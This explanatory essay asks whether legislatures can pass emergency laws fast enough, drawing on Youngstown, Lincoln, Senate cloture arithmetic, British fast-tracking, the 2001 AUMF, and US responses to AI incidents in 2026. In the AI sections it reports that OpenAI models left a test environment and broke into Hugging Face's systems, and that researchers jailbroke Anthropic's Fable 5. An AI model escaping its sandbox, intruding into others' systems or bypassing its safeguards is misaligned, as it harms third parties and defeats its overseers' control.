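# Whether legislatures can act fast enough to authorize AI emergency responses

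## What has to happen before a legislature has authorized an emergency response?

Governments often respond to emergencies by ordering people to stop what they are doing or by taking control of property. Officials in a constitutional system need a legal basis for such acts, and there may not be one for a new kind of emergency. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or threatened serious harm, a government might want to order the developer to switch the model off, or to take over the data center where copies of it run, and find that no statute allows it. A legislature authorizes a response when it gives the executive legal power to take an action that the executive could not otherwise lawfully take.

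A legislature is fast enough if the law granting authority is in force before the harm that the action would prevent. The elapsed time, measured from the triggering event to a law in force, has to be shorter than the time from the same event to the harm. A statute that takes ten days is in time for a harm six weeks away but too late for one that is complete the same day. If the damage occurs in stages, a statute that comes too late for the early damage can still be in time for the rest.

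### Why a president needs a statute

In the leading American case, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take control of the nation's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, after the United Steelworkers announced a strike. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts that he could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to order the workers back for eighty days, but a Republican Congress had passed that law over his veto and it had a reputation as anti-labor. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again later that month. Congress neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. The companies sued, and on June 2, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president had no power to make it. The steelworkers then struck for 53 days.

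Lawyers now rely less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, formerly Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by granting that broad and undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". He then sorted presidential acts by how they stand to the will of Congress, in three categories that the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions* summarizes:

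- With the express or implied authorization of Congress, the president's authority is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on events and on the legal thinking of the day.
- Against the expressed will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the lowest category because Congress had legislated on labor disputes and chosen not to include seizure as a remedy.

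A new statute puts an action in the top category. This helps in practice as well as in law, because most emergency orders need the cooperation of people outside the government, and a company whose lawyers think an order will fail in court has a reason to resist or stall.

### Three legal routes in a crisis

An executive can use a statute already on the books, act first and seek approval afterwards, or obtain a new statute.

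Using an existing statute is quickest because the legislature has already acted. Some of these statutes grant standing emergency powers, which take effect only when a stated condition is met or a declaration is made. But an existing statute may not suit the emergency. Taft–Hartley covered the strike Truman faced but offered a remedy he did not want, even though Congress knew that type of dispute well.

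Abraham Lincoln acted before Congress had authorized him to. When Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Congress was not due to meet until December. He ran the war for three months without it, as the Library of Congress's exhibit note *Lincoln's Message to Congress* records. On April 15 he issued a proclamation calling out 75,000 militia and summoning Congress for July 4. Before Congress met, he also blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge review the detention. In his July 4 message he told Congress that he had taken some of these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. On August 6, almost four months after Sumter, Congress approved his orders on the army, navy and militia as if it had authorized them in advance.

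The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four in the Prize Cases of 1863, in which the owners of captured ships argued that only Congress could put the country at war. Justice Robert Grier wrote for the majority that a president faced with an actual war had to meet it without waiting for Congress. He added, as a fallback argument, that if Lincoln had needed Congress's approval, its later act had ratified the blockade. The four dissenters thought that Congress could not make the earlier captures lawful after the event.

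Congress took longer to act on Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus. In May 1861, Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend it. Lincoln, in *Message to Congress*, claimed that the president also had this power as commander in chief. The act of August 6 did not address the question, and Congress did not legislate on it until March 1863. An executive that acts first may therefore get approval for some of its actions and wait nearly two years for approval of the rest.

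### Where the time goes

The third route, a new statute, involves several steps besides the votes. Somebody has to detect the event and recognize it as an emergency. The executive has to decide what power it lacks and ask for it. Lawyers draft a text, a committee examines it, and each chamber debates and votes. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Considering Legislation on the House Floor* (2025), the two chambers must pass the bill in identical form. If their versions differ, they exchange amendments or negotiate a compromise, and vote again. Then the president signs the bill.

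Several of these steps can take almost no time. A president who asked for the power will sign within hours, drafters can start before the crisis, and both chambers have ways to bypass committees in an emergency. But no procedural rule can speed up detecting the emergency or deciding to ask for the power, so the number of days a bill spends on the floor is only the minimum time a new law needs.

### The House of Representatives

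The House has two fast procedures for passing bills. One is suspension of the rules, which is also the most common way the House passes bills. Members debate for 40 minutes, cannot offer amendments from the floor, and vote once. A bill needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and the Speaker can ordinarily use the procedure only from Monday to Wednesday.

A bill with narrower support needs a special rule, which is a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate for that bill. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, and the House adopts the resolution by simple majority. Notice requirements can still delay the bill, because House rules normally require its text to have been public for 72 hours before members consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour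 Rule")* (2025) lists an exemption for measures declaring war or a national emergency, but a bill that gave the executive new powers over AI companies would not obviously qualify.

A determined House majority can waive the 72 hours and pass a bill in about a day. It first adopts a special rule that removes the one-day wait for further special rules on the subject. It then adopts a second one that brings up the bill and waives the notice period, and passes the bill, all on one calendar day. The majority can also meet the one-day wait by adjourning briefly and starting a new legislative day. On June 23, 2016, the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 for what was formally a new legislative day, and took up the rule at 2:33. Opponents of such shortcuts call them "martial law" rules.

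### The Senate, when one senator objects

The Senate can be quicker still. Its fastest procedure is unanimous consent, in which a senator proposes on the floor that a bill pass, and it passes if no senator objects. Party staff check for objections beforehand through an email alert known as the hotline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026), the floor step usually takes minutes. Senators can also agree unanimously to hold a recorded vote at once, as they did in 2001 on the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) after the September 11 attacks.

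If even one senator objects, the leadership must use cloture, the vote that limits debate. On most bills it must do so twice, because senators can filibuster (delay by unlimited debate) both the motion to proceed, which asks the Senate to take up the bill, and the bill itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* works through a typical case, in which the Senate sits eight hours a day, Monday to Friday.

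On Monday, day 1, the majority leader moves to proceed to the bill and files a cloture motion signed by 16 senators. The Senate cannot vote on cloture until the second day of session afterwards, which is Wednesday. If 60 senators agree, the Senate can consider the motion to proceed for up to 30 more hours. If it uses all 30 at eight hours a day, it agrees to take up the bill the following Monday, day 8. The leader then files cloture on the bill itself, and the Senate votes on that on Wednesday, day 10. After another 30 hours, the Senate passes the bill the next Monday, which is the 15th calendar day and the 11th day of session.

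That total assumes considerable obstruction. After cloture each senator may speak for only one hour, so a senator without allies would struggle to fill 30 hours. A lone objector can reliably impose only the wait before each cloture vote. If nobody else used the debate time, the Senate could vote to proceed on Wednesday and pass the bill on Friday. If opponents used all of it and the Senate sat through the nights and the weekend, the final vote would fall on Sunday.

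The Senate can get past the motion to proceed faster in two ways. Under a 2013 rule change, if both party leaders and seven more senators from each side sign the cloture motion, the vote comes on the next day of session. The Congressional Research Service's *Invoking Cloture in the Senate* (2021) notes that this also removes the 30 hours of debate after cloture at that stage. The leadership can also put the text into a House amendment to a bill that the Senate has already passed. A motion to take up a House amendment is not debatable, so only one round of cloture remains. In the table below, the 15-day figure is from the Congressional Research Service, and the others apply the same rules to different conduct by senators.

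| How the Senate handles the bill, starting on a Monday | Calendar day of the final vote |
|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | 1 |
| One objector, and nobody else uses the debate time | 5 |
| All 30 hours used twice, with the Senate sitting day and night | 7 |
| Text in a House amendment, all 30 hours used once, eight-hour weekdays | 8 |
| Both leaders sign the first cloture motion, all 30 hours used on the bill, eight-hour weekdays | 9 |
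| All 30 hours used twice, eight-hour weekdays | 15 |

Every row after the first also assumes 60 votes at each attempt and a bill that is ready for the floor. Rule XIV lets a senator have a bill placed directly on the Senate's calendar without going through a committee. Once the Senate has invoked cloture on any matter, it must finish that matter before turning to another, even an emergency, unless all senators agree to set it aside. If a crisis broke out during that time, the count could therefore start up to 30 hours later.

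Without 60 votes in the Senate, a bill can be blocked indefinitely. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and could change the threshold with 51 votes, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they disagree about doing so. At least four members of their caucus publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster, according to *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026), while exemptions for particular categories of bill seem to have wider support. An exemption for emergency legislation would be of that type. The president could still veto the legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the exemption would mostly help Congress pass measures the president had requested.

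### One day in a Westminster parliament

British ministers obtained emergency powers over steelworks in one day, whereas Truman had waited 55 days to learn that he lacked a comparable power. In April 2025, negotiations with Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, broke down, and the government feared that the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe would close. It recalled Parliament from the Easter recess. Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), the official record, shows that the Commons met at eleven o'clock on Saturday, April 12, and that ministers presented a bill for debate the same day. By 5:34 that afternoon, LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025) reported that both Houses had passed it unopposed, and UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025) gives the act the same date.

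Normal British procedure is slow. The House of Lords Library's *Fast-tracking legislation* sets out the recommended gaps in the Lords: two weekends before the main debate on a bill, 14 days before the committee stage, another 14 after it if the bill is long and complex, and three sitting days before the last stage. But the government controls the timetable of the Commons and can compress a bill's stages there with one motion. The Lords have to agree to suspend a standing order of 1715 that forbids taking two stages of a bill on one day, and they usually do. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation*, from 2009, lists nearly fifty fast-tracked bills, including the anti-terrorism bills of 1974 and 1998 and a bill about the local tax on holiday caravans. Most of them went through the Commons in a day.

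No member of the Commons has anything like a senator's power to object, and the government usually controls the majority that votes on its request. British speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast Congress could pass a contested bill.

### Whether legislatures should lead at all

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that legislatures are badly placed to lead in a crisis. Before a crisis, members cannot foresee which powers the executive will need. Once it has begun, they have too little information and too many people to coordinate, so they hand the executive broad power. This does not alarm Posner and Vermeule, because they think public opinion and elections restrain presidents more than statutes do.

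Either chamber of Congress can pass a bill in a day if nobody blocks it, so the complaint about slowness is only partly right. Delay on the floor mostly reflects disagreement, which the rules exist to protect. The complaint about information is harder to answer, because members who pass a bill within a day of receiving it are likely to rely on the executive's draft and account of the facts.

Oren Gross, also a law professor, accepts that officials will sometimes have to act outside the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposes that they do so openly and submit to the judgment of the public, which may ratify the act through its representatives or punish the official. He wants to protect ordinary law, because rules that a court or legislature stretches to cover an emergency stay stretched afterwards. Officials can't be sure of ratification, and Gross intends that uncertainty to discourage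 them from breaking the law for anything less than a grave danger. Critics reply that a frightened public will ratify almost anything. The model also suits orders to private companies less well than acts that officials can carry out themselves, such as Lincoln's blockade. A company can go to court, as the steel firms did in 1952, and an official who has openly admitted to acting outside the law has conceded most of the case.

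Other scholars would have legislatures delegate the powers beforehand. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes a statute, passed in calm times, that would let a president act immediately for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless Congress voted to continue them, by a larger majority each time. Congress would not have to draft or pass a bill in the first days of an emergency. But legislators would have to write the statute without knowing which emergency will come, which is the problem Posner and Vermeule raise. If they define the powers precisely enough to limit the executive, the statute may not cover the emergency that occurs, and broadening it to do so may remove most of the limits.

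## What did the US Congress do after the AI incidents of 2026?

In June 2026 the US government wanted to restrict access to a new AI model but had no statute written for that purpose. The Commerce Department used export law instead, and the developer, Anthropic, took the model offline. In July, models belonging to another developer, OpenAI, broke into a third company's systems. Members of Congress introduced a bill within days of the break-in's disclosure and more bills in September, but none had become law by early December.

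### Three days from release to shutdown

On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their frontier models, the most capable at the time, before release. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight an overreach that would chill speech and innovation. Five developers already let a Commerce Department office test their models before release, but that office has no statutory authority, according to The Next Web.

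On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer within hours. The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30,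 18 days after imposing them. The public got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A new statute would have taken longer than the letter did. If a bill with 60 supporters had reached the Senate floor on Monday, June 15, one objecting senator could have delayed the final vote for about a week. A larger group that used every hour of debate, both on taking up the bill and on the bill itself, could have delayed it for about two weeks on the ordinary weekday schedule, until the controls were almost over.

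### An export law applied to an AI model

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. It can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter to notify it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but an order covering foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented.

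In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He was writing before anyone outside the dispute had seen the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* then examined the two provisions that Commerce had cited and found the legal basis more doubtful. The first was a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to people from every country, and Commerce did not explain which military uses it had in mind. The second was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

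Neither provision settles whether anyone had exported anything. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would probably count. But an ordinary customer only sends prompts and gets answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

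Commerce could reply that foreign competitors copy models by distillation, in which they ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak because the regulations already exclude a program's machine-readable form from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

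In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered such use. The House seems to have noticed this gap before the Commerce Department acted, but the bill was still not law in June, when Commerce sent a letter claiming much of the power the bill would have granted.

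Outside the law schools, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected on free-speech grounds, as it had in the 1990s when the government used export controls against encryption software. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, said the order imposed the same mandatory preclearance that the White House had disclaimed on June 2.

### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the order. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein reports, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls reluctantly and as a last resort after the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI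 models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce that code too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

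Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and it gave Moussouris the report. But it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison, while the government published no comparable account of its evidence. The administration's motives were also harder to judge because of its long-running quarrel with the company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

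No court ruled on the order, so Commerce's reading of the law remains untested. Legion LegalTech sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Doubts about the order's legality did not delay Anthropic, which disagreed publicly but complied the same evening.

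The government gained more from the dispute than it had originally ordered. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in his letter lifting the controls. The company agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for its future models as well as the two in dispute. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. Developers are probably more likely to comply with such a request just after seeing the government shut off a competitor's product.

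Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress would have to supply standards and a procedure if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

### A bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, after containing it, but did not then know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A power to order a shutdown is of little use until officials know which developer to order. The June order would not have helped much either, because barring foreigners from using a model does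 not stop it from misbehaving in its developer's own tests.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) presented both incidents as background to the bill. The bill came 41 days after the order to Anthropic, so the sponsors may well have started work before the July break-in.

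Even if the bill had passed quickly, the power would not have been usable at once, because the sponsors left a federal cybersecurity agency to decide by rule which companies, models and incidents the law would cover. Rulemaking can take longer than the votes, so for an emergency, the delay would be best measured up to the day those rules took effect.

The White House meanwhile continued to rely on agreements with companies. On August 4, several technology companies came to Washington to review its draft of a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

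### Kennedy's request and Paul's objection

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that by mid-September senators had three AI bills before them and no date for a vote on any. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a safety bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed to require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States.

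In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy said that an AI bill would be impossible before the November midterm elections and probably also in the lame-duck session. He thought his narrower idea was the only one with a chance in the near term. On Wednesday, September 16, he asked for unanimous consent to advance it as the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop it.

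The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Kennedy's argument that people must keep the ability to shut down a system they can no longer control. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and, in the worst case, escapes effective human control. He said he wanted to balance innovation with public safety, and he left the switch with the companies so that the government would not control it.

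Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing requirements on it. He said that AI is spreading through the whole economy and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the programs that analyze prescriptions. He offered instead to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

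Paul's question about prescription software was about how the bill defined an advanced model. Committees usually work out such definitions, but a request for unanimous consent bypasses them. Kennedy still had reason to be impatient, because eight weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure and a general study of superintelligence would not have produced a better definition soon.

Kennedy's bill, which Paul blocked, would have regulated what companies had to build. It would not have authorized an emergency response, because it gave the executive no power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would have granted that power.

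### Why the Senate talks stalled

One senator's objection explains only part of the delay. If 60 senators had supported Kennedy's bill, the leadership could have overcome a lone opponent in about a week, but there was no such agreement. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found that Democrats generally favored heavier regulation than Republicans did, with wide disagreement inside each party. The clash over the kill switch was between two Republicans.

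The most promising negotiation was between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without a bipartisan agreement, the committee could not mark up a bill (debate and amend it) until the lame-duck session. Members of Congress usually spend October of an election year campaigning at home, so missing a deadline in late September delays a bill by at least a month.

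### The SI Force

On October 4, without waiting for the election, the president announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force for the administration's work on AI. He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name follows an executive order for federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

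Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the SI Force's job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with industry and public groups. A president can assign that work to his own officials without asking Congress. A compulsory order to a developer would still need a statute, such as the one Commerce relied on in June. It is unclear what, if anything, the SI Force has since required of developers, or whether it relies on any particular statute.

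### The bills in December

On December 2, 173 days after the order to Anthropic and 134 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His speech had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare one, and no vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill, which would also pause work on advanced AI, had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September.

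| Measure | Main sponsors | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | House bill | Passed the House in January; not yet law when Commerce acted in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Paul objected on September 16 |
| AI safety bill | Hawley | No date for a vote in mid-September |
| Bipartisan AI safety bill | Cruz and Klobuchar | Still under negotiation on September 29 |
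| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | In the Senate Commerce Committee on December 2 |

Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to reintroduce his. Democrats won both chambers in November and will decide which bills get a vote, but most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has preferred to deal with developers himself.

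These delays are weak evidence of how Congress would behave in a catastrophe. None of the incidents caused mass harm. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion, and in June the two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. A senator who thought the risks were exaggerated could object without fearing blame for deaths the next week. The administration also does not appear to have asked Congress for emergency powers over AI models. It had found an export law that worked, at least for 18 days, so members had less reason to hurry.

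By December, Congress still had not enacted a shutdown power, even though both incidents were public, the affected company was asking for a statute in June, and the House had voted in January to fill the gap in export law. If another model had caused an emergency that month, officials would have had to start by looking for an older law that might fit, as they did in June.

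## How did Congress authorize force within three days of the September 11 attacks?

Both chambers of Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. President George W. Bush signed it on September 18, so it became law seven days after the attacks. This was still in time for the war it authorized, because the United States did not begin bombing Afghanistan until October 7.

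Congress gave Bush much less authority than he had asked for. But the law has remained in force for years after the war in Afghanistan ended, and presidents have used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

### From the first draft to the vote

On September 12, White House lawyer Timothy Flanagan had to write an authorization for a war against an enemy the government had not yet identified. According to Radiolab's *60 Words, 20 Years* (2021), he looked up the text Congress had passed for the Gulf War in 1991, copied it into a new document and edited it. The White House gave the draft to congressional leaders the same day.

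The leaders of both parties negotiated the wording themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) explains that they bypassed the committees, which therefore wrote no reports on the measure. Other members sent suggestions through their leaders.

The draft let the president use force against those responsible for the attacks, and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". The Congressional Research Service reads that phrase as permission to attack any nation, group or person in the world, at the president's sole discretion and without a time limit. Gregory Johnsen, the journalist whose reporting Radiolab used, says the word "aggression" particularly worried members, because a president could apply it to almost anything and never have to ask Congress again.

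Negotiators struck out the phrase. The new version authorized force to prevent future terrorism by the same people who had carried out or supported the September 11 attacks. The negotiators also added references to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that restricts how long a president can keep troops in combat without congressional approval.

Some of the deleted language reappeared, apparently as a compromise, in a new preamble clause recognizing the president's constitutional authority "to deter and prevent" international terrorism. The Supreme Court held in 1889 that a preamble cannot confer powers, but Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, worried that people would read the clause as a new grant of power. When Bush signed the resolution, he noted that it recognized this authority.

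On Thursday, House Democrats met in the Capitol basement to review the revised text. Barbara Lee, a second-term member from California, told them it was still too broad and open-ended, and she remembers colleagues nodding. The leadership still settled on the text by the end of the evening. Members wanted to show they stood with the president.

On Friday morning, the Senate parties discussed the final wording from 9:15 to 10:15, and the Senate passed the authorization 98 to 0 before 11:00. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, asked senators to vote from their desks and then go straight to the buses waiting to take them to a memorial service at the National Cathedral. Senators could each make a five-minute statement after the vote, according to the official transcript, the Congressional Record's *2001 Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act* (2001).

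Daschle wrote four years later that the White House had made one more request that morning, asking him minutes before the vote to insert "in the United States and" after "appropriate force". He refused because he thought the change would let the president use sweeping powers at home, potentially against American citizens. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official record of the debate does not reflect this account.

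The House took up the resolution that evening. Its members agreed unanimously to five hours of debate and a single motion to send the text back for changes. John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, used that motion to propose requiring the president to report to Congress every 60 days. But the Senate had already agreed to hold no more votes until after the following Wednesday, so any change would have delayed the law by most of a week. The House rejected Tierney's motion and passed the resolution 420 to 1.

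### The operative sentence

The grant of power is a single 60-word sentence. The negotiators left much of the White House draft unchanged.

| | White House draft, September 12 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be targeted | Those behind the attacks, and any future source of terrorism or aggression | Those who planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did |
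| Who decides who they are | The president | The president |
| Amount of force | All that is "necessary and appropriate" | The same |
| Named enemy | None | None |
| Place | Not stated | Not stated |
| End date | None | None |
| Reports to Congress | Not mentioned | Only what the War Powers Resolution already required |

The words "he determines" let the president decide who was responsible without publishing evidence or getting anyone's agreement. The clause about harboring extended the law to the Taliban, who governed Afghanistan and sheltered the al-Qaeda leader, Osama bin Laden. Earlier authorizations had allowed force against countries, but the Congressional Research Service found none that allowed it against "organizations or persons", which can be much harder to identify and may never surrender.

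Several members who voted yes saw these problems. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, told the Senate that it was authorizing force before anyone knew for certain who had attacked. Feingold asked how the country would know when it had beaten an enemy that could regroup. He described the resolution as a loan of the war power to the president, though the text set no end date. The Congressional Record's *Authorizing Use of United States Armed Forces* (2001) shows that in the House, Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia, said that only the "slim anchor" of the reference to September 11 limited the language. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, warned that without a defined enemy nobody could tell when the war was over.

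### Barbara Lee's dissent

Lee had a minute and a half to explain her vote. She told the House that military action would not prevent further terrorism, that the president could wage war without the resolution, and that a country in mourning should pause and consider the consequences. She had decided how to vote at the cathedral that day, where a clergyman prayed that "as we act, we not become the evil we deplore".

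In a longer written statement, Lee compared the vote with the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, which President Lyndon Johnson used as authority for the Vietnam War. She quoted Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who had opposed it. Lee, who had trained as a psychiatric social worker, told Radiolab that people should not make decisions while they are grieving and afraid.

Several colleagues urged her to change her vote, and one told her it would end her career. Within days she had received 20,000 emails and had plainclothes police guarding her office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Storm Greets Lone Dissenter in Vote to Broaden Bush’s Powers* (2001). Her constituents kept re-electing her, but nobody could have been sure of that in September 2001, so other members with doubts had good reason to voice them in a speech and still vote yes.

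A senator with Lee's views could have delayed the vote for days by refusing unanimous consent. The House leadership also used unanimous consent to bring up the resolution, and no one, including Lee, objected. An objection there would have caused less delay, because the majority could have adopted a special rule instead.

### Detention and surveillance

The AUMF does not mention prisoners. About a month into the war in Afghanistan, Bush cited it in an order on detaining and trying enemy combatants, and the military later held hundreds of men at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. John Bellinger, a legal adviser in Bush's administration, told Radiolab the reasoning was that a power to kill enemy fighters includes the lesser power to lock them up.

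The Supreme Court largely agreed in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The government was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, in the United States without charge. Five justices concluded that the AUMF authorized his detention. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's leading opinion treated detention as a "fundamental incident" of using military force (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations), because it keeps fighters from returning to the battlefield. But O'Connor also held that a citizen must have a fair chance to contest the government's case before a neutral decision-maker.

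The Supreme Court recognized a limit to the AUMF in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), when it found nothing in the law that authorized the special military tribunals Bush had created for detainees.

The administration also used the AUMF to defend a secret program that wiretapped Americans without warrants. Daschle revealed the last-minute request of September 14 in reply. He wrote in *Congress didn't give Bush right to spy* that warrantless wiretaps had never come up during the "two harried days" of negotiation. HeraldNet's *U.S. war powers denied* (2005) pointed out that, if Daschle remembered correctly, Congress had explicitly refused a power that the White House was now calling implicit.

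### "Associated forces" and the Islamic State

The government's definition of the enemy grew to include al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". That last phrase is not in the AUMF, and the earliest use Radiolab could find was in a 2004 memo by Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense. It is based on co-belligerency, a principle from the laws of war under which a country at war with one party is also at war with anyone who joins that party's side.

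The principle is fairly easy to apply to states, which usually join wars openly, but harder to apply to militant groups, which split, change names and share members. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which the United States bombed repeatedly in Yemen, formed only in 2009 and had its own leadership. When Johnsen asked the Pentagon which groups counted as associated forces, it told him the list was classified.

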